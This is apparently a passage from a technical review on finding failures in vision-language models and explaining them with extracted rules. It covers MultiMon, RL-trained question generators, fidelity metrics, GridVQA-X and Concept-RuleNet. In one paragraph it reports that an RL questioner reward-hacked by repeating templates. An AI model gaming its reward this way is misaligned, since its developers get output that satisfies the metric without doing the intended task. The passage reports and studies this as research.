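All the rules so far use conditions that someone defined in advance, such as a word or an object label. A language model can instead read a set of failures and describe what they have in common. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system that does this. The paper applies MultiMon to CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to convert text into numbers, so its results concern descriptions of images, not answers to questions.

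MultiMon first compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection to find those that CLIP encodes almost identically but a separate language model treats as different in meaning, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". At least one of the two encodings must then be wrong, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The system gives the 150 best pairs to GPT-4 and asks what general kinds of failure they show. GPT-4 replies in sentences, for example that the encoder doesn't distinguish between quantifiers such as "few" and "many". GPT-4 then writes 82 new pairs for each description, and MultiMon counts how many CLIP also encodes almost identically.

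Tong and colleagues found 14 kinds of failure, including confusion about negation, numbers and spatial relations. At least half of the new pairs succeeded for 12 of them, and at least three quarters succeeded for 7. When GPT-4 guessed without seeing any pairs, it named only 2 of the 14, and on average 29.3% of the new pairs succeeded. The descriptions therefore came mainly from the data rather than from GPT-4's prior knowledge of such encoders.

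Testing a rule on new cases avoids the main statistical weakness of mining, since the rule is fixed before the test data exist. But the success rate can't be read as the rule's confidence, because GPT-4 is prompted for pairs that an encoder with the described failure might confuse, and it will tend to produce the most promising ones. Rules in ordinary language are also vague in scope, so a model that interpreted "confuses quantifiers" more broadly might get a lower rate.

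Researchers could adapt the method to VQA by collecting pairs of different questions about the same image that receive the same answer, such as the questions about the mustache, the ground and the bed. A language model might propose the rule "When a banana is prominent, the model gives it as the answer to any question about a material", which researchers could then test on new photographs of bananas. Such a rule could include activities, comparisons between objects or the style of a picture, which are difficult to express as items in a table.

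### Training a model to find failures

Two projects from 2026 train a model to ask questions that another model will get wrong. In Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, a questioner looks at a photograph from COCO and writes questions about it. The model under test answers them, and a third model, the verifier, judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. The questioner learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

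R = a · (difference in meaning + difference in wording) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are constants. The questioner gains only if its question is valid and the answer is wrong, and it gains more if the question differs from earlier ones.

With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both the questioner and the tested model, the tested model answered 32.2% of the valid questions wrongly before training and 47.6% afterwards. The best method without reinforcement learning reached 39.9%. These figures rely on judgments by Gemini 3 Flash, and people agreed with it on whether an answer was correct only 75% of the time. The error rate also varies with the model that writes the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29% of the questions from the small questioner and 39% of those from a larger one.

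The terms that reward variety had a large effect. The next table shows the results with neither, one or both of them. Variety of wording is measured by the questions' first two words.

| Reward for variety | Wrong answers (%) | Variety of wording | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 0.16 | 108 |
| Meaning | 56.5 | 0.19 | 118 |
| Meaning and wording | 47.6 | 0.53 | 126 |

Without these terms, the questioner kept using a few templates, such as questions starting with "How many". Jain and colleagues reasonably call this reward hacking, since the questioner raised its reward in a way they hadn't intended. But the repetitive questioner may be more useful to someone looking for rules, because a single template that makes the model fail two thirds of the time is closer to a rule than a varied collection of hard questions.

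The final output groups the questions by the skills they require. It shows, for example, that Qwen3-VL-8B failed on about half the questions that involved recognising logos. It doesn't show which logos the model confused or what it answered instead, so nobody could use it to predict the model's answer to a new question.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) organises the search in advance by listing 24 abilities, such as recognising colours, and eight ways to make a question harder, such as adding a negation or a hypothetical condition. The questioner writes several questions about the same image and ability. It is then trained to prefer questions that the tested model answered wrongly over those that it answered correctly or that had no answer. After four rounds, the accuracy of the tested model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53% on the generated questions.

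The questions were also difficult for models that were not used in the training. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 73.8% and GPT-4o 83.9%, while people answered every question correctly. One of the paper's comparisons gives GPT-4o a higher error rate of 34.47%, but this is exactly the error rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B after training, so the comparison probably names the wrong model.

FuzzingRL produces mainly a list of failures, but Xu and colleagues also describe some patterns. The models tended to answer "yes" too often to certain yes/no questions, and their accuracy fell sharply when there were more than five objects to count. Sometimes an answer changed when "closer to you" became "closer to the camera". These statements are nearly rules, but the paper gives no figures for how often each one holds. The tendency to answer "yes" would be easy to measure by asking both "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple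 green?" about the same apple, since a model that follows the rule would answer "yes" to both.

Researchers could also mine rules from the failures that these tools collect. Each case already consists of a question, an image and an answer, so they would only have to add object labels and search for words and objects that often occur with the same wrong answer. The rules' confidences would be misleading, because the questioner selects questions that cause errors. But researchers could test the rules on ordinary questions and edited photographs that the questioner did not help choose.

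## How much of a model's behaviour the rules account for

Counterexamples and edited images mostly test one rule at a time. Even if every rule in a set passes, the set may describe only a small part of what the model does. Two measures apply to the set as a whole:

coverage = share of cases that match at least one rule

fidelity = share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the model

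Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of cases in which the rules give the correct answer. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) distinguishes the two by using "predictivity" for how well the rules fit the real labels. The invented example below compares two sets of rules for the same model.

| Question | Annotators | Model | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
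| What sport is this? | tennis | tennis | tennis | tennis |
| What sport field is in the background? | soccer | tennis | soccer | tennis |
| What color is the grass? | brown | green | brown | green |
| How many legs does the giraffe have? | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| What is the man holding? | kite | umbrella | kite | (no match) |

Set A answers all five questions correctly but matches the model's answers on only two, so it describes the model poorly. Set B answers only two correctly, but it gives the model's answer on all four questions it covers, including two that the model gets wrong. Its coverage and fidelity are both 80%.

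The 2021 classifier has the same problem as set A. Dancette and colleagues scored it against the annotators' answers, so its 42.26% accuracy doesn't measure its fidelity to any model. They compared individual rules with the models' answers, but not the classifier as a whole.

The published scores put only loose limits on the classifier's fidelity to UpDown, one of the tested models. If we ignore partial credit and treat each answer as right or wrong, the fidelity could be anywhere from about 26% to 79%. UpDown's accuracy is 21 points higher than the classifier's, so the two must have given different answers to at least 21% of the questions. On the easy questions, the classifier scored 61.13% and UpDown 76.69%. These scores add up to 137.82%, so both must have been right about at least 37.82% of the easy questions, or 26% of the whole validation set.

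### Measuring fidelity on held-out cases

A fair measurement uses cases that played no part in choosing the rules:

1. Run the model on questions that it wasn't trained on, and convert its answers to a standard form.
2. Divide the cases into two halves, keeping all questions about the same image or pair of images together.
3. Mine rules from the model's answers in the first half. Use only this half to choose the thresholds, the method for settling conflicts between rules, and the default answer for questions that match no rule.
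4. Apply the rules to the second half and count how often they give the model's answer.

The rules' fidelity needs to be compared with a baseline. If a model answers "yes" to a quarter of all questions, a program that always answers "yes" has a fidelity of 25%. A stricter baseline gives the model's most common answer to each type of question, and the rules are informative only to the extent that they do better than this baseline.

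Researchers should also report fidelity separately for the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the rules match all its correct answers but none of its wrong ones. The rules' fidelity is 90%, but they explain none of the errors, which the researcher probably wanted to understand.

Researchers routinely measure fidelity for simpler models. *RuleMatrix* (2018) held back a quarter of each dataset and reached a fidelity of over 90% on most. Fidelity generally rose as the method drew more samples, up to eight times the number of training examples. Anyone who can still run a VQA model could likewise collect more of its answers before mining rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracted rules from language models that screen text for harmful content. On five datasets, the rules matched one model's verdicts 71% to 98%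 of the time. A model that chooses between a few verdicts is much easier to imitate than one that chooses among thousands of answers, so neither result indicates what fidelity to expect in VQA.

### Too many rules to read

The 2021 rules match 98.4% of the validation questions, but there are 115,718 of them, even after Dancette and colleagues selected the best rule for each training example. That is about one rule for every 3.6 training examples. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take more than 320 hours, and still wouldn't be enough to predict the classifier's answers, because each answer depends on a weighted vote among all the matching rules.

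A list shortened to only the most confident or most frequent rules would contain many near-duplicates. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) therefore treats the task as choosing a varied set of rules from a large collection. It points out that overlapping rules create ambiguity and need a way to settle conflicts.

*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. The method first discards rules that are too inaccurate or have too many conditions. It then picks the rule that covers the most cases, removes every rule that overlaps too much with it, and repeats these two steps until it reaches a maximum number of rules. It was designed for tables of labelled data, but a researcher could use a model's answers as the labels.

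In VQA, this procedure could remove the most interesting rules. Suppose {what, sport} → tennis is accurate enough to be a candidate. It covers every case covered by {what, sport, racket in the image} → tennis, so picking the general rule eliminates the specific one. A rule for skateboarding that also contains "what" and "sport" would be eliminated for the same reason. The short list would then have good coverage but give "tennis" for questions that the model usually answers with "skateboarding".

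Antony and colleagues compared several other methods on twelve datasets. The rules from two well-known methods, IDS and RIPPER, covered only 35% and 31% of the test cases on average, so the rest got a default answer that explains nothing. A third method, DefragTrees, covered far more, but on seven of the datasets it produced rules with eight or more conditions.

Computing time is another obstacle. IDS compares whole sets of rules, weighing their accuracy against their number, length and overlap. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) reports that the IDS code could not run in a practical time with more than 1,000 candidates. The 2021 classifier has over 100,000, so nearly all of them would have to be discarded before the selection could start.

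*NN2Rules* (2022) shows the trade-off most clearly. It converts a neural network completely into rules, so the full list has a fidelity of 100%. A shortened list agrees with the network less often, but the first few rules account for most of the fidelity. If the same holds for VQA, a few hundred rules could describe a large share of a model's answers. Those rules would mostly cover common questions, though, and the rule about stove burners would be among the first dropped.

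Restricting the rules to one subject avoids some of this loss. A researcher could extract 30 rules for questions about sports and report their fidelity on those questions alone. The list would be readable and could include rare exceptions, but it would not describe how the model answers questions about colours or clocks.

### What lists of words and objects cannot express

Some behaviour remains out of reach however many rules the researcher keeps. Consider two questions about the same photograph:

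- Is the dog behind the man?
- Is the man behind the dog?

The questions "Is the dog behind the man?" and "Is the man behind the dog?" contain the same words, and the image contains the same objects, so both cases have identical rows in the table. Any set of rules based on the table must give them the same answer. If the dog is behind the man, the correct answers are "yes" and "no", and a model that gets both right is doing something that these rules can't describe.

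*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) used such pairs from Winoground, a collection of images with captions that have the same words in a different order. The researchers turned the captions into yes/no questions, two with the answer "yes" and two with "no" for each pair. If a detector finds the same objects in both images, rules based only on words and objects will score exactly 50%. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 64.42%, so it probably used word order or the layout of the image at least some of the time. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 104 questions, which would give a margin of error of about nine points.

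Negation causes a similar problem. "Is the man who is not wearing a hat sitting?" and "Is the man who is wearing a hat not sitting?" contain the same words, but "not" negates a different verb in each. The table also has no items for absent objects, so no rule can require that an image contain no dog.

The table also omits positions, although models evidently use them. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) altered the internal codes that tell a model where each part of an image is. Mirroring the horizontal codes reverses the order of every pair of objects in different columns, while shuffling them at random reverses it half the time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shuffling changed half as many left-right answers as mirroring did, as expected if the answers depend on the objects' order. The ratio ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 in other models and on another test, so order may not be the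 whole explanation.

The researchers also asked models to read single printed words. When they altered the horizontal codes, the models read none correctly, but about a third of their answers began with the same letters as the word spelled backwards. This suggests that the models order letters by their position, which no list of objects can represent.

A table of rules is also limited because it has to list the results of a computation case by case. To describe a model that reads clocks correctly, it would need a separate rule for each of the 720 times a clock can show. A formula needs only two measurements, the angles of the hands. The hour is the hour hand's angle divided by 30 degrees, rounded down, and the minutes are the minute hand's angle divided by 6 degrees. Similarly, the table needs a separate rule for every kind of object to express the single principle "answer yes if the object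 named in the question is in the image".

The rules would be able to express more if they included items for positions, counts or absent objects. But each addition multiplies the number of possible antecedents, which brings the statistical problems described earlier.

### The same answers from different procedures

A model might not arrive at its answers by following the extracted rules, even if the rules match its answer in every held-out case. On ordinary clocks, for instance, choosing the thicker hand as the hour hand gives the same reading as choosing the shorter one. The answers can't show which procedure the model uses unless the data include clocks whose longer hand is thicker.

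*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether a set of rules determines a network's output. It calls a set contradictory if no network could satisfy every rule, and defective if some input could have more than one output without breaking any rule. Read strictly, a typical set of mined VQA rules is contradictory because a question can match one rule for "tennis" and another for "soccer", and defective because a question that matches no rule could have any answer.

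Even rules that determine every answer don't determine how the network computes it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate it, such as

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These expressions agree on all four possible inputs, so comparing answers cannot show which one a network uses. Méloux and colleagues looked inside a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing intermediate values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and each matched several different groups of neurons.

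Access to every neuron couldn't settle the question for such a small network, so a table of recorded answers can't settle it for a VQA model. Whether this matters depends on what the rules are for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. Rules with high fidelity on new cases would meet the prediction part of this standard for similar questions and images, but they would be a poor guide to which part of the model to change or how it will behave on unfamiliar images.

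### GridVQA-X: a test with a known shortcut

Researchers seldom know which procedure a model uses, so they can't easily tell whether an explanation of it is right. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training models to behave in known ways. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" The pentagons are the targets, and the circle is the anchor. Harder questions have two or three anchors.

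The dataset has two versions. In the first, the generator places extra blue pentagons where they don't count, for example to the right of the circle. Counting every blue pentagon regardless of position gives the correct answer only 36.07% of the time. In the second version, every blue pentagon is in the area that counts, so this shortcut always works.

Belsare and colleagues trained the same type of model on each version. The model trained on the first version answered nearly all of that version's questions correctly. The model trained on the second scored 100% on its own data but 49% on the first version. It still correctly answered every question that asked only about an object's colour and shape, such as "Is there any red circle?". But in sparse grids, it correctly answered only 8% of the counting questions that had two anchors and specified both colour and shape. This is good evidence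 that it ignored the spatial condition. Showing that its wrong answers equalled the total number of matching shapes would be more direct evidence.

The researchers then applied five explanation methods to both models. Three of the methods produce maps of the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. The table gives the average share of each map's weight that fell on the targets and anchors. Each model was tested on sparse grids from its own dataset. The averages for DIME are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

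| Method | Spatial model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Belsare and colleagues conclude that the methods can't tell spatial reasoning from the shortcut. DIME and MultiViz score almost the same on both models, and MultiSHAP scores higher on the shortcut model. However, a high score for the shortcut model is not necessarily an error, because a perfect map of the shortcut would highlight all the blue pentagons, all of which are targets in the second dataset.

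MultiSHAP also highlighted the extra pentagons when it explained the spatial model. Belsare and colleagues count this as a mistake because those shapes don't affect the answer. But the model has to check each pentagon's position before excluding it, and moving one to the other side of the circle would change the count.

The other two methods, EMAP and InterSHAP, give a single score for how much a model combines the question with the image. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to such combinations. The shortcut does combine the two, since the model has to take "blue pentagon" from the question and find the pentagons in the image, although Belsare and colleagues call EMAP's result a hallucination. The score can't show which combination the model used. For the spatial model, EMAP's score fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three, and InterSHAP's fell from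 0.921 to 0.629. Belsare and colleagues had expected both scores to rise with the number of anchors.

GridVQA-X didn't test rule mining, but its design shows that mining would need data on which different kinds of model give different answers. On the second dataset, a spatial model and a shortcut model should both answer every question correctly, so their records, and any rules mined from them, would be identical. Only the first dataset, with its extra pentagons, can distinguish the two models.

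The table would also need items for the number of objects. If a researcher added an item for "four blue pentagons in the image", the shortcut model's answers should yield a nearly perfect rule from that item to "4", but the spatial model's answers should not.

### Letting the rules make the prediction

A developer can build a system that uses rules to make its decisions. Its explanation then can't be entirely separate from the decision, which a description of an existing model can be. The 2021 classifier works this way, but it was 21 points less accurate than UpDown.

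Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, combine rules with a vision-language model. Their system classifies images and doesn't answer questions. A vision-language model first lists visual features of sample training images from each class. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, uses these lists to propose conditions and combine up to three of them into a rule. For a new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each condition holds. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its conditions, and a class receives the score of its best rule. The system then calculates

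final score = (1 − λ) · score from the original model + λ · score from the rules

where λ is the weight of the rules. In one example, the original model gave the correct type of blood cell, a basophil, a probability of 0.48 and another type 0.52. The rules gave the basophil 0.95. With λ = 0.5, its final score is 0.715.

A person can see which rule contributed to the decision and check its conditions against the image. Poor rules are also easier to notice. For example, an earlier method, Symbol-LLM, used "high demand for housing" as a condition for recognising dense residential areas in satellite photographs, but demand is not visible in an image. Only part of the decision is transparent, however, because the original model still contributes to the final score and another neural network judges whether each condition holds.

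Adding the rules didn't lower accuracy in the main experiments. The next table shows results for satellite photographs, with InstructBLIP as the original model.

| Weight of the rules (λ) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model alone) | 41.33 |
| 0.3 | 49.33 |
| 0.7 | 57.33 |
| 0.9 | 48.00 |

Raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.9 made the decisions more transparent but lowered the score by 9 points. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 75. If the test set was that small, the difference is only seven images. The original model was weak at this task, which left room for improvement. The table doesn't show how the rules would perform alone.

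*NeuroRule* (2026) tested rules without such a blend by training rule sets to imitate neural networks on three clinical datasets. On familiar kinds of data, the accuracy of most rule sets levelled off slightly below that of the networks. On unfamiliar data, the rules were more accurate than the networks. That helps with prediction but makes the rules a less faithful description of the networks, because they can only be more accurate where they give different answers.

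The same applies to Concept-RuleNet. With λ = 0.7, its accuracy on the satellite photographs was 16 percentage points higher than InstructBLIP's, so the two must have classified at least 16% of the photographs differently. Concept-RuleNet's rules come from training images and GPT-4o-mini, not from InstructBLIP's answers, and they don't explain why InstructBLIP was wrong.

Some methods alter the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, which replaces an image classifier's final layer with one trained to respond to a small number of recognisable features. A separate algorithm then derives rules from those features. The rules describe the altered classifier, and a researcher would still have to measure their fidelity to the original.
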